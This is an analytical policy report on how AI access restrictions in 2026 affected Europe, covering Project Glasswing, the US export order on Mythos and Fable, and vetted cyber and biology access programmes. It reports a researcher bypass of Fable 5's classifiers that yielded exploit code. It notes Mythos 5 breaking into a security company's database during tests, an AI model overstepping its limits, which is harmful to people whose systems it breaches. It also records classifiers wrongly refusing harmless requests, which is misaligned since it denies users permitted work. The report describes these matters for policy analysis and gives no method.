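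Companies or states that trail the leader in AI protect Europe against some dangers better than others. A leader can overcharge customers for years only if its lead lasts for years, and competition has prevented that so far. Rivals that were always six months behind would be excellent protection against high prices. Losing access to the leader's AI would do damage within days, so Europe would need a good enough substitute already running. A small group trying to take power might need only a few months with AI that nobody else could match, so rivals six months behind would be poor protection against a coup.

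### Fewer attackers or weaker holders

The right balance between preventing misuse and limiting the holders' power depends partly on how many holders there are.

Suppose that each holder independently has a probability *p* of using a model for a catastrophic attack in a given year. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each holder of a powerful model independently has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one does so is 0.05 percent with five holders and 63 percent with 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why safety advocates worry so much about open weights. When anyone can download a model, someone is likely to misuse it even if malice is very rare.

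Going from one holder of the strongest AI to five could greatly reduce the danger of one holder dominating, because the other four could resist with comparable AI. Increasing the number from five to 10,000 would probably add much less protection. A handful of holders therefore seems better than either one or everyone, at least for abilities that could kill on a large scale.

The holders of the strongest AI can check one another only if they are independent. Five American companies that rent from the same cloud providers and obey the same president may check one another in the market, but Europe can't count on them to resist an order from the US government. To prevent political leverage or a coup, some holders would have to be outside that government's control.

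The type of capability also matters. For biological weapons, preventing misuse should come first, because one attacker could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. Letting thousands of people design dangerous viruses would do little to protect anyone from a powerful company or state.

For abilities such as planning, persuasion and running large organisations, concentration is probably more dangerous than wide access. A criminal with an excellent AI planner could do limited harm, but a government that alone had AI far better at planning than any human could outmanoeuvre its opposition, its courts and its neighbours. If many others had the same ability, they could respond.

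Cybersecurity lies between these cases because defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

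The critic's argument is stronger for organisations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw until the update is installed. Epoch tested this with GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security repair before users receive the update. For six releases, the model turned published repairs into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

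A temporary restriction makes sense here. Defenders get the model first and use the lead to repair what they can before access widens. AISI describes the lag of open models as this kind of preparation time, and it lasts only a few months. But if the first users are all American, Europe will face the danger after those months without having been able to use the model to prepare.

### Comparing the remedies

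The main proposals affect misuse and concentration differently.

| Remedy | Effect on the holders' power | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wider release | Weakens it, but only for models that developers release | Increases the risk, permanently if the weights are public |
| Outside oversight | Makes abuse harder but leaves the lead in place | Little increase |
| Shared or public ownership | Transfers it to the owners | Little increase if access stays limited |
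| Limits on capability | Stops the lead growing if everyone complies | Slows the growth of new dangers |

Releasing a model's weights publicly works best against market power, because no developer can then raise the model's price or withdraw it. But public release does nothing about a stronger model that a company never releases, so it is weak protection against a coup or against governments being left uninformed about such models.

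Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems with several independent parties, which would leave roughly a handful of holders rather than one or thousands. A parliament or a court with access to strong AI, for example, could examine how the government was using its own. The researchers also want firm rules on what company leaders and officials may ask AI to do, audits for secret loyalties, and a requirement that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

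*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that companies extend their safety policies to internal models, control which people and systems may use those models, and set up a board to oversee their deployment. Companies would also share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies. Critics could object that a company can't be trusted to supervise itself, especially if it believes the winner will take everything. Outside inspectors would need the legal right to see unreleased models and enough expertise to understand them.

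Oversight can also concentrate power. If only the executive branch of one government can inspect the strongest models, a president could learn about an extraordinary new ability before the legislature or the public does, and take control of it. Inspectors who report to several institutions or countries would be safer. The White House's current framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk is voluntary and, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open-source models.

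Public ownership would give citizens some say over AI, but a state that owned the best AI would also control the police and the army, which is close to the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most. Joint ownership by several democracies would be safer because no single leader could direct the system, though the partners would have to agree on how to run it. The experts who advised the Commission on frontier AI considered how Europe might build its own. Building it would at least add an owner outside American control.

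Limits on capability are the only remedy in the table that addresses both misuse and concentration, because they slow the development of the strongest models while others catch up. They depend heavily on inspection. If honest companies stopped at the limit and another continued in secret, its lead would be larger than if nobody had agreed to stop.

The case for prioritizing outside oversight is therefore the strongest. Oversight adds little to the risk of misuse, and limits on capability can't work without it, though it would not protect Europe from a cutoff.

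## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government each decided, without needing Europe's consent, whether Europeans could use some of the strongest AI models. In April Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos, only to organisations it had chosen. In June the US government ordered the company to shut out all foreigners from Mythos and from a public model built on the same system. Anthropic was mainly worried about criminals, and the US government about foreign intelligence services.

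### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April with Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The model's skill at this came from its general ability to understand and change complex code, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. All eleven outside launch partners were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

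In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, Anthropic says it withheld the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Competitors would soon have similar models and might release them anyway, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start repairs first.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. They came from more than 15 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

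That is a sensible way to choose a small number of users. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every European hospital that runs Windows benefits. But a firm that makes patient-record software for one country's hospitals would probably never meet a threshold of 100 million people, and no American partner would check its code. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, but it had offered places to about 200.

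### The Commission asks for access

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview early. In May it was still the only public body in Europe to have done so, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, he avoided the question.

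OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Regnier said this would also be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic.

Anthropic may have been cautious because the EU can punish the companies whose models it examines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, notes that leading laboratories have preferred to work with AISI because it has no regulatory power. But OpenAI faced the same regulators and made its offer anyway. Security may have mattered more, since every new user of a restricted model is another possible source of a leak, and Regnier gave no details of how the Commission would protect the model.

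In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, and in early June it authorised the agency to use it. The US government intervened before the two sides had agreed on what ENISA could do with the model.

### The American order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help a hacker.

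Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the workaround gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic's *Statement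 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any developer. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards for Fable 5 and found both extraordinarily strong.

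American officials had good reason to worry about the capabilities behind the safeguards. US security agencies said in June that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, though iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately. Still, banning foreigners was an odd response to a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could have bypassed it the same way.

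### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a single company, by private letter, that the company needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner in the world.

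The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remotely used software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say what the user has received beyond an answer. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

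A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

### Trusted partners at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the cutoff. Reuters reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* that several delegations talked to Lutnick around the opening dinner about exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

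Emmanuel Macron, the French president, appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, as Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Von der Leyen similarly described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI that could make good use of American frontier models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders that "no single lab should be making the decisions", as Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports.

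The summit ended without an agreement on access. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to Clubic, the US government refused Britain's request for its own exemption, even though a British institute had been among the first to test Mythos. A deal would have helped European defenders, but Clubic points out that the US government would still have decided who counted as trusted and could have changed its mind.

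### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Only American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, not the foreign partners discussed at Évian. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests.

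Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but most of Glasswing's partners abroad had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, yet it said it was still coordinating with the US government on when to give them access. The government could therefore influence access without a formal ban.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of approved partners, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. Kessler told Congress that after the Anthropic letter, companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow this process, so a company might reasonably doubt how voluntary it is.

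ENISA had still not tested Mythos on 7 July because the Commission and Anthropic were negotiating the terms, ABC Color reported. Bertuzzi wrote the same day that the agency had already gained restricted access, but this access seems to have been only formal. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

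By then five months had passed since the launch of Glasswing, and more than three since Anthropic's offer. The formal American controls had lasted only 18 days. They made the talks harder, and foreign access stayed uncertain after the controls ended, but much of the delay came from the argument over what ENISA could do with the model. The version ENISA received was also already out of date, because Anthropic had since made Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give the newer model to ENISA or, according to Bloomberg's source, to AISI.

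### How many flaws did defenders repair?

Within weeks, Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Any difference in how easy the bugs were to find in the two versions could hardly explain such a large gap.

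Anthropic also used Mythos to search for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count for this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
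| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed only about 4 percent of the listed flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws.

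The table probably makes the project look worse than it was. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone repaired more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole register lists as fixed. But outsiders can't check most of what the partners did. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

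Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was better than earlier Claude models, but the best model may matter less than having people to do the repairs. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They used their own staff, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. A European hospital supplier could have done the same without a place in Glasswing.

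### How much time did the restriction buy?

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 12 July, the programmer Simon Willison judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class, though he was discussing the models in general, not testing their hacking skills (Willison, 2026). If he was right, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor lasted about three months from the announcement of Mythos.

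People who find a software flaw usually give its maker 90 days to repair it before publishing the details, so the head start was long enough for about one round of repairs. Large companies could use that time well, but many volunteers couldn't, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

Criminals probably had to wait longer, until an open-weight model was as good as the restricted ones. If the lag was the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July, this would have happened between August and November.

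### Did anyone misuse Mythos?

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview almost at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors got into the model and shared it with a small group, who had guessed where to find it online from the naming patterns of earlier models. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid attention. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found no sign that they had affected its own systems.

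This was lucky, because a criminal group could have got in the same way. The intruders hadn't copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access once it discovered them.

No criminal attack using Mythos is publicly known. This is only mildly encouraging, because a careful attacker wouldn't reveal which model they had used. The worst known harm occurred during Anthropic's own tests, when Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database. Restricting outside users doesn't prevent such accidents.

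### What it cost Europe

European companies lost little when Fable 5 disappeared. It had been public for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and companies could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Some may still have had trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that software that switched automatically to the newest model could break. American customers lost access to Fable 5 for the same length of time.

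The harm to defenders was probably greater, though nobody has measured it. In mid-June no European bank had Mythos, while JPMorganChase had been using it since April. European banks benefited when American partners repaired shared software, but they couldn't use the model to search for flaws in programs they had written themselves. The order also delayed any use of the newer Mythos 5 by the European organisations that Anthropic had just admitted to Glasswing.

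Regulators had the clearest grievance, because no EU body could test Mythos. For months the Commission had to judge the model's danger from what Anthropic and the British had published. By September, ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). ENISA could use those models to help find flaws in European software, but not to learn what an attacker with Mythos would be able to do.

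The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the Commission, in its July action plan, accepted that safety can justify limits on access but complained that providers often don't make their criteria clear. The complaint was largely fair. Anthropic had described what its partners had in common, but a Portuguese water company couldn't learn from that how to apply or where to appeal. Publishing every detail could help a criminal pose as a suitable applicant, but that doesn't justify withholding the basic conditions from a public authority.

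Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model was also about two-thirds cheaper to use than Mythos Preview.

The events of 2026 provide very little evidence of how such restrictions affect medicine or science. Glasswing was a cybersecurity programme, and hospitals' diagnostic software kept working throughout. No laboratory could have built its research around Fable 5 in three days. Cutting biologists off from a model they had used for a year could do far more harm, and the restriction might have to last longer because developing vaccines takes longer than repairing software.

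### Company control and government control

Europe had more influence over Anthropic than over the US government. Anthropic wanted customers and had competitors, so the Commission could point to OpenAI's offer while negotiating. Lobbying worked, but it took months and secured access to an older model. Competition gave Europe no leverage over the US government, which restricted Anthropic by order and OpenAI by request in the same month.

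The June cutoff may also have ended quickly because it hurt Americans. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from citizens, so the US government had in effect taken a popular product away from its own voters and companies. Greenberg Traurig now advises businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case another order comes. If Anthropic and its competitors find a reliable way to check nationality, the next order could cut off Europeans without affecting American customers, and the US government would be under much less pressure to lift it.

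## Can dangerous capabilities be withheld without shutting out doctors, scientists and defenders?

In June 2026 the US government sorted users of the strongest models by nationality, which is a poor predictor of whether someone wants to attack a hospital or protect it. Developers instead try to sort users by who they are, where they work and what they ask a model to do. The public gets a strong model with filters on its most dangerous abilities, and people who pass checks get some of those abilities back. This graded access now works reasonably well for most defenders of computer systems, but less well for biologists. It stops working once anyone can download an equally capable model.

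### From application to answer

A developer can give different groups different levels of access to the same model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can reach, are the same underlying model with different filters.

Suppose a hospital security team in Porto finds a flaw in its patient-record software and wants to know whether a criminal could exploit it. Anthropic's public model will help repair the flaw but may refuse to write a working attack, so the hospital can apply to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, shows a passport or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital also describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts, for example by requiring more than a password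 to log in. Account protection matters because a criminal who can't pass the vetting could steal an approved user's account.

Approval loosens the filters without removing them. A classifier trained on written rules about what to allow still checks the hospital's requests. If it flags a request as too risky, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A doctor whose harmless question is rerouted this way still gets an answer, though a worse one.

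Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let dangerous ones through, so a developer has to decide which mistake it prefers. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because attackers disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic also stores Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. The records can reveal patterns across requests, such as a user asking about the same flaw in a hundred companies' systems, when any one of those questions would look like defence. Storage is awkward for a hospital whose requests might contain patient data. Anthropic is developing a version in which the customer stores the records and automated monitoring runs on them there.

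If the records show a violation of its policies, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A provider can therefore correct vetting mistakes.

### What defenders can get

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide cybersecurity work into levels. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real |
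| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Similar defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and access to specialised cyber models |

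This is much better than the arrangement in the spring, when Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. A Portuguese water company, for example, can now read the conditions and apply. Volunteers who maintain open-source software qualify for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Most operators of critical infrastructure need no higher level of access, and a team that only reviews code and installs patches can use the public models.

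Applications for the higher access levels take longer, and the wait is less predictable. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application together with the US government. A European grid operator that wants to use AI to test its most sensitive systems therefore still depends on the US government's cooperation, even though no export control is in force.

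OpenAI is stricter about its newest models. Someone with Daybreak Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps the standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone below Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Daybreak Red.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its appeals process is weak. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain what caused it. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them. Losing the tool this way could be very damaging for someone dealing with an attack.

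Many small hospitals have no security team and depend on an outside firm. OpenAI lets approved users test a client's systems with permission, but they can't pass their access on to the client. Anthropic requires a second approval for client work, and the firm's staff must operate the model and review everything before the client sees it. Approving outside firms is probably the most practical way to reach small organisations, since one firm can serve dozens of them.

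### Why biology is harder

A security tester can show a contract from a network's owner permitting the test. In biology, no one can give equivalent permission, because the danger is to everyone. Legitimate and harmful work may also look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

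Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology. After it retrained the classifier in August, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results and symptoms, and help healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks.

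It still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic said this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. So doctors regained much of what they needed within two months, but scientists developing treatments had to wait.

Those scientists now have two main routes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser biology filters on several models, including Mythos. Anthropic developed this access with the US government. While Anthropic was enrolling the first participants, its *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted places for researchers around the world. However, biologists and chemists with those places could use only the weaker Opus models.

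The other route, OpenAI's, is open only to organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. Permitted purposes include vaccines, diagnostics, genomics and public health. The institution needs controls against misuse by its own staff, a named person to oversee access, and a way for employees to report misconduct. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover the cost if someone sues OpenAI over use of the institution's login details that breaks the terms.

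These are sensible precautions, but they make a biology application much more demanding than one for basic cyber defence. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, which it describes in *Request access* as a limited release for eligible institutions. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

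### How much legitimate work do the filters stop?

Neither company says, in describing its programmes, what share of legitimate requests its filters block. Anthropic's 85 percent is a relative reduction, so the new classifier would divert 3 of every 100 biology questions if the old one diverted 20, but 9 if the old one diverted 60. The figure also doesn't separate harmless questions from those that Anthropic meant to stop.

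The mistakes can be silly. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude in April to find interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to their code. The system blocked the request as a possible violation of its policy on hacking. Both companies acknowledge that approved users run into such blocks too.

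Anthropic's test scores offer some indirect evidence. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its filters on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, so the filters lowered the score by less than one point. But the average across all fields might barely change even if the filters made the model useless to a virologist.

On another test, which involved designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and the weaker Opus 5.5, with its filters off, scored 82.6 percent. A biologist would therefore lose little by using Opus 5.5 for that task, provided the filters were off. Loosening the filters on weaker models for many scientists might do more good than giving a few scientists access to the strongest model.

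The companies already keep records of requests, so they could measure wrongful refusals properly by asking outside biologists and security experts to judge a random sample of the blocked ones. Publishing the results by profession would show whether wrongful refusals are mostly a nuisance for programmers or a serious obstacle to medicine.

### Does vetting favour rich institutions?

Restricting access does shut out defenders to some extent, and more so at the higher levels. An organisation whose own staff want Red Team Access must show that its testers are qualified and that it has a mature security programme, with evidence such as a recognised certificate or at least a year of paying outsiders to report flaws. A large bank already has all this, but a regional hospital may not, as it may have only two people responsible for all its computers.

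In biology, a big university has lawyers to read OpenAI's terms and an office to monitor staff. A five-person laboratory in Plovdiv may have neither, so it has a harder time proving that it won't build a weapon, even though it is no more likely to build one.

The developers have made some allowances. A small security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to public health teams and other groups working on disease defence. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered credits to research projects, some of which could also get exemptions from the biology filters.

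These allowances help, but a company chooses who receives a grant and can end the scheme. Anthropic stopped taking applications for the rare disease grants on 2 August. It would be better to let a trusted body vouch for small applicants. A national research council could confirm a laboratory's identity and purpose, and a university could run the secure accounts on its behalf. Under the EU's plans for health records, a public body in each country will similarly check what researchers want the data for.

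### The Commission's Action Plan

The European Commission wants the criteria for access to be clear and to suit European organisations. Its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, published on 7 July 2026, contains three measures on access and testing.

The measure that most directly addresses this problem is a European blueprint for structured access, which the European Commission is to write with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would advise AI providers on how to grant access to public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers. The Commission wants it to include criteria for each type of organisation, security conditions, and a way to speed up access for those who qualify. Providers would also tell the EU early about planned access programmes. Such notice might have spared European officials some of their scramble in April.

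The blueprint is also meant to set out what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will separately explore whether member states could buy access together. A joint contract might secure better terms from Anthropic, but it wouldn't override an American export order.

The European Commission promised this blueprint by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. In late November, the web page for the Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still contained only the plan. The blueprint that Snabe delivered on 30 November is a different document, about industrial AI.

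The Commission also wants Europe to have its own organisation for testing frontier models before release, because most of the leading independent testers are outside the EU. It will invite bids to set one up and expects it to be working in 2027 (European Commission, 2026). The testers would have to cover cybersecurity and could also give early warning of dangers in biotechnology. They would assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, but wouldn't certify that it complies with the law.

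The third measure is a secure platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and public authorities can test AI for cyber defence. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build it by the end of 2026, using simulated networks. A hospital could use it to check whether an AI agent that repairs software also crashes the patient records system, without endangering patients. But participants must pay their own costs and bring their own access to a model, so the platform will do little for a hospital that a developer has vetted and turned away.

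The blueprint has no legal force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record. The Commission couldn't fine a developer for ignoring the blueprint. It would have to rely on persuasion and on its separate powers over the riskiest models under the AI Act.

Guidance could still be useful, because developers need a way to judge thousands of European applicants they don't know. A common list of what counts as a hospital or a water company would save them work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) warns that European and American procedures could diverge, which would leave developers with inconsistent rules and slow access for defenders. The Commission could avoid much of this by accepting checks that a developer has already made.

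The blueprint can do much less about the American government's influence. European criteria might persuade Anthropic that a Danish vaccine institute deserves access, but they don't bind American officials.

The Commission also urges organisations to start using available AI models, including open ones, to find flaws. It plans a trial in which companies and public bodies lend staff or AI tools to the maintainers of important open-source software. Glasswing found flaws far faster than volunteers could repair them, so this modest trial may protect hospitals sooner than access to a better model would.

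### What restriction costs and what it prevents

A calculation with invented numbers shows how vetting changes the risk. It uses one formula:

expected successful attacks = users × share who are attackers × chance that an attacker succeeds

Suppose ten million people can use a dangerous capability, one in a million of them wants to attack someone, and each attacker has a 5 percent chance of success in a year. Suppose also that 200,000 researchers need the capability, and that vetting would admit 50,000 people and lower the rate of attackers to one in ten million. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the provider vetted and admitted all 200,000 researchers.

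| Invented example, per year | Open to everyone | 50,000 vetted users | 200,000 vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are attackers | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected attackers | 10 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Researchers shut out | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |

Restricting the capability to 50,000 people cuts the expected number of attacks by a factor of 2,000. Most of the reduction comes from having 200 times fewer users, and the rest from the vetting. But the restriction also makes 150,000 researchers less effective at their work.

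Most of that loss is avoidable. If all 200,000 researchers had access, the risk would still be 500 times lower than if everyone did. Even if vetting the extra 150,000 achieved nothing, leaving them as likely to be attackers as anyone else, the expected number of attacks would be 0.00775 a year, about a sixty-fifth of the figure for open access. The case for restricting a capability to people with a good reason to use it is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping the list of users short.

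The example also leaves out attackers who fail the vetting and turn to the public version, which may be the same model with filters. If each of the ten attackers had a 1% chance of getting past the filters, they would add 0.005 expected attacks, or 20 times the risk from the 50,000 vetted users. A developer worried about misuse should probably spend more effort on the public filters than on turning away laboratories.

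Real attackers would differ from the hypothetical ones. A corrupt biologist inside a vetted institute might be much more likely to succeed than a member of the public, and a spy might have convincing credentials. If vetted attackers succeeded half the time instead of one time in 20, the risk from 50,000 users would be 0.0025, still 200 times lower than with open access.

### When an open model catches up

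Critics object that restricting access to a model works only temporarily, because an open-weight model will soon have the same ability and no one will vet its users. On cyber tasks, the evidence mostly supports them, since open-weight models have been only months behind.

Suppose, in the invented example, that an open-weight model matches the restricted one after six months and that everyone who wants the capability then has it. The restriction prevents almost all the expected attacks in the first six months and none after that. It lowers the expected number of attacks from 0.5 to about 0.25 over one year, and from 2.5 to about 2.25 over five years. The number of attacks prevented is the same in both cases, but it is a smaller share of the five-year total.

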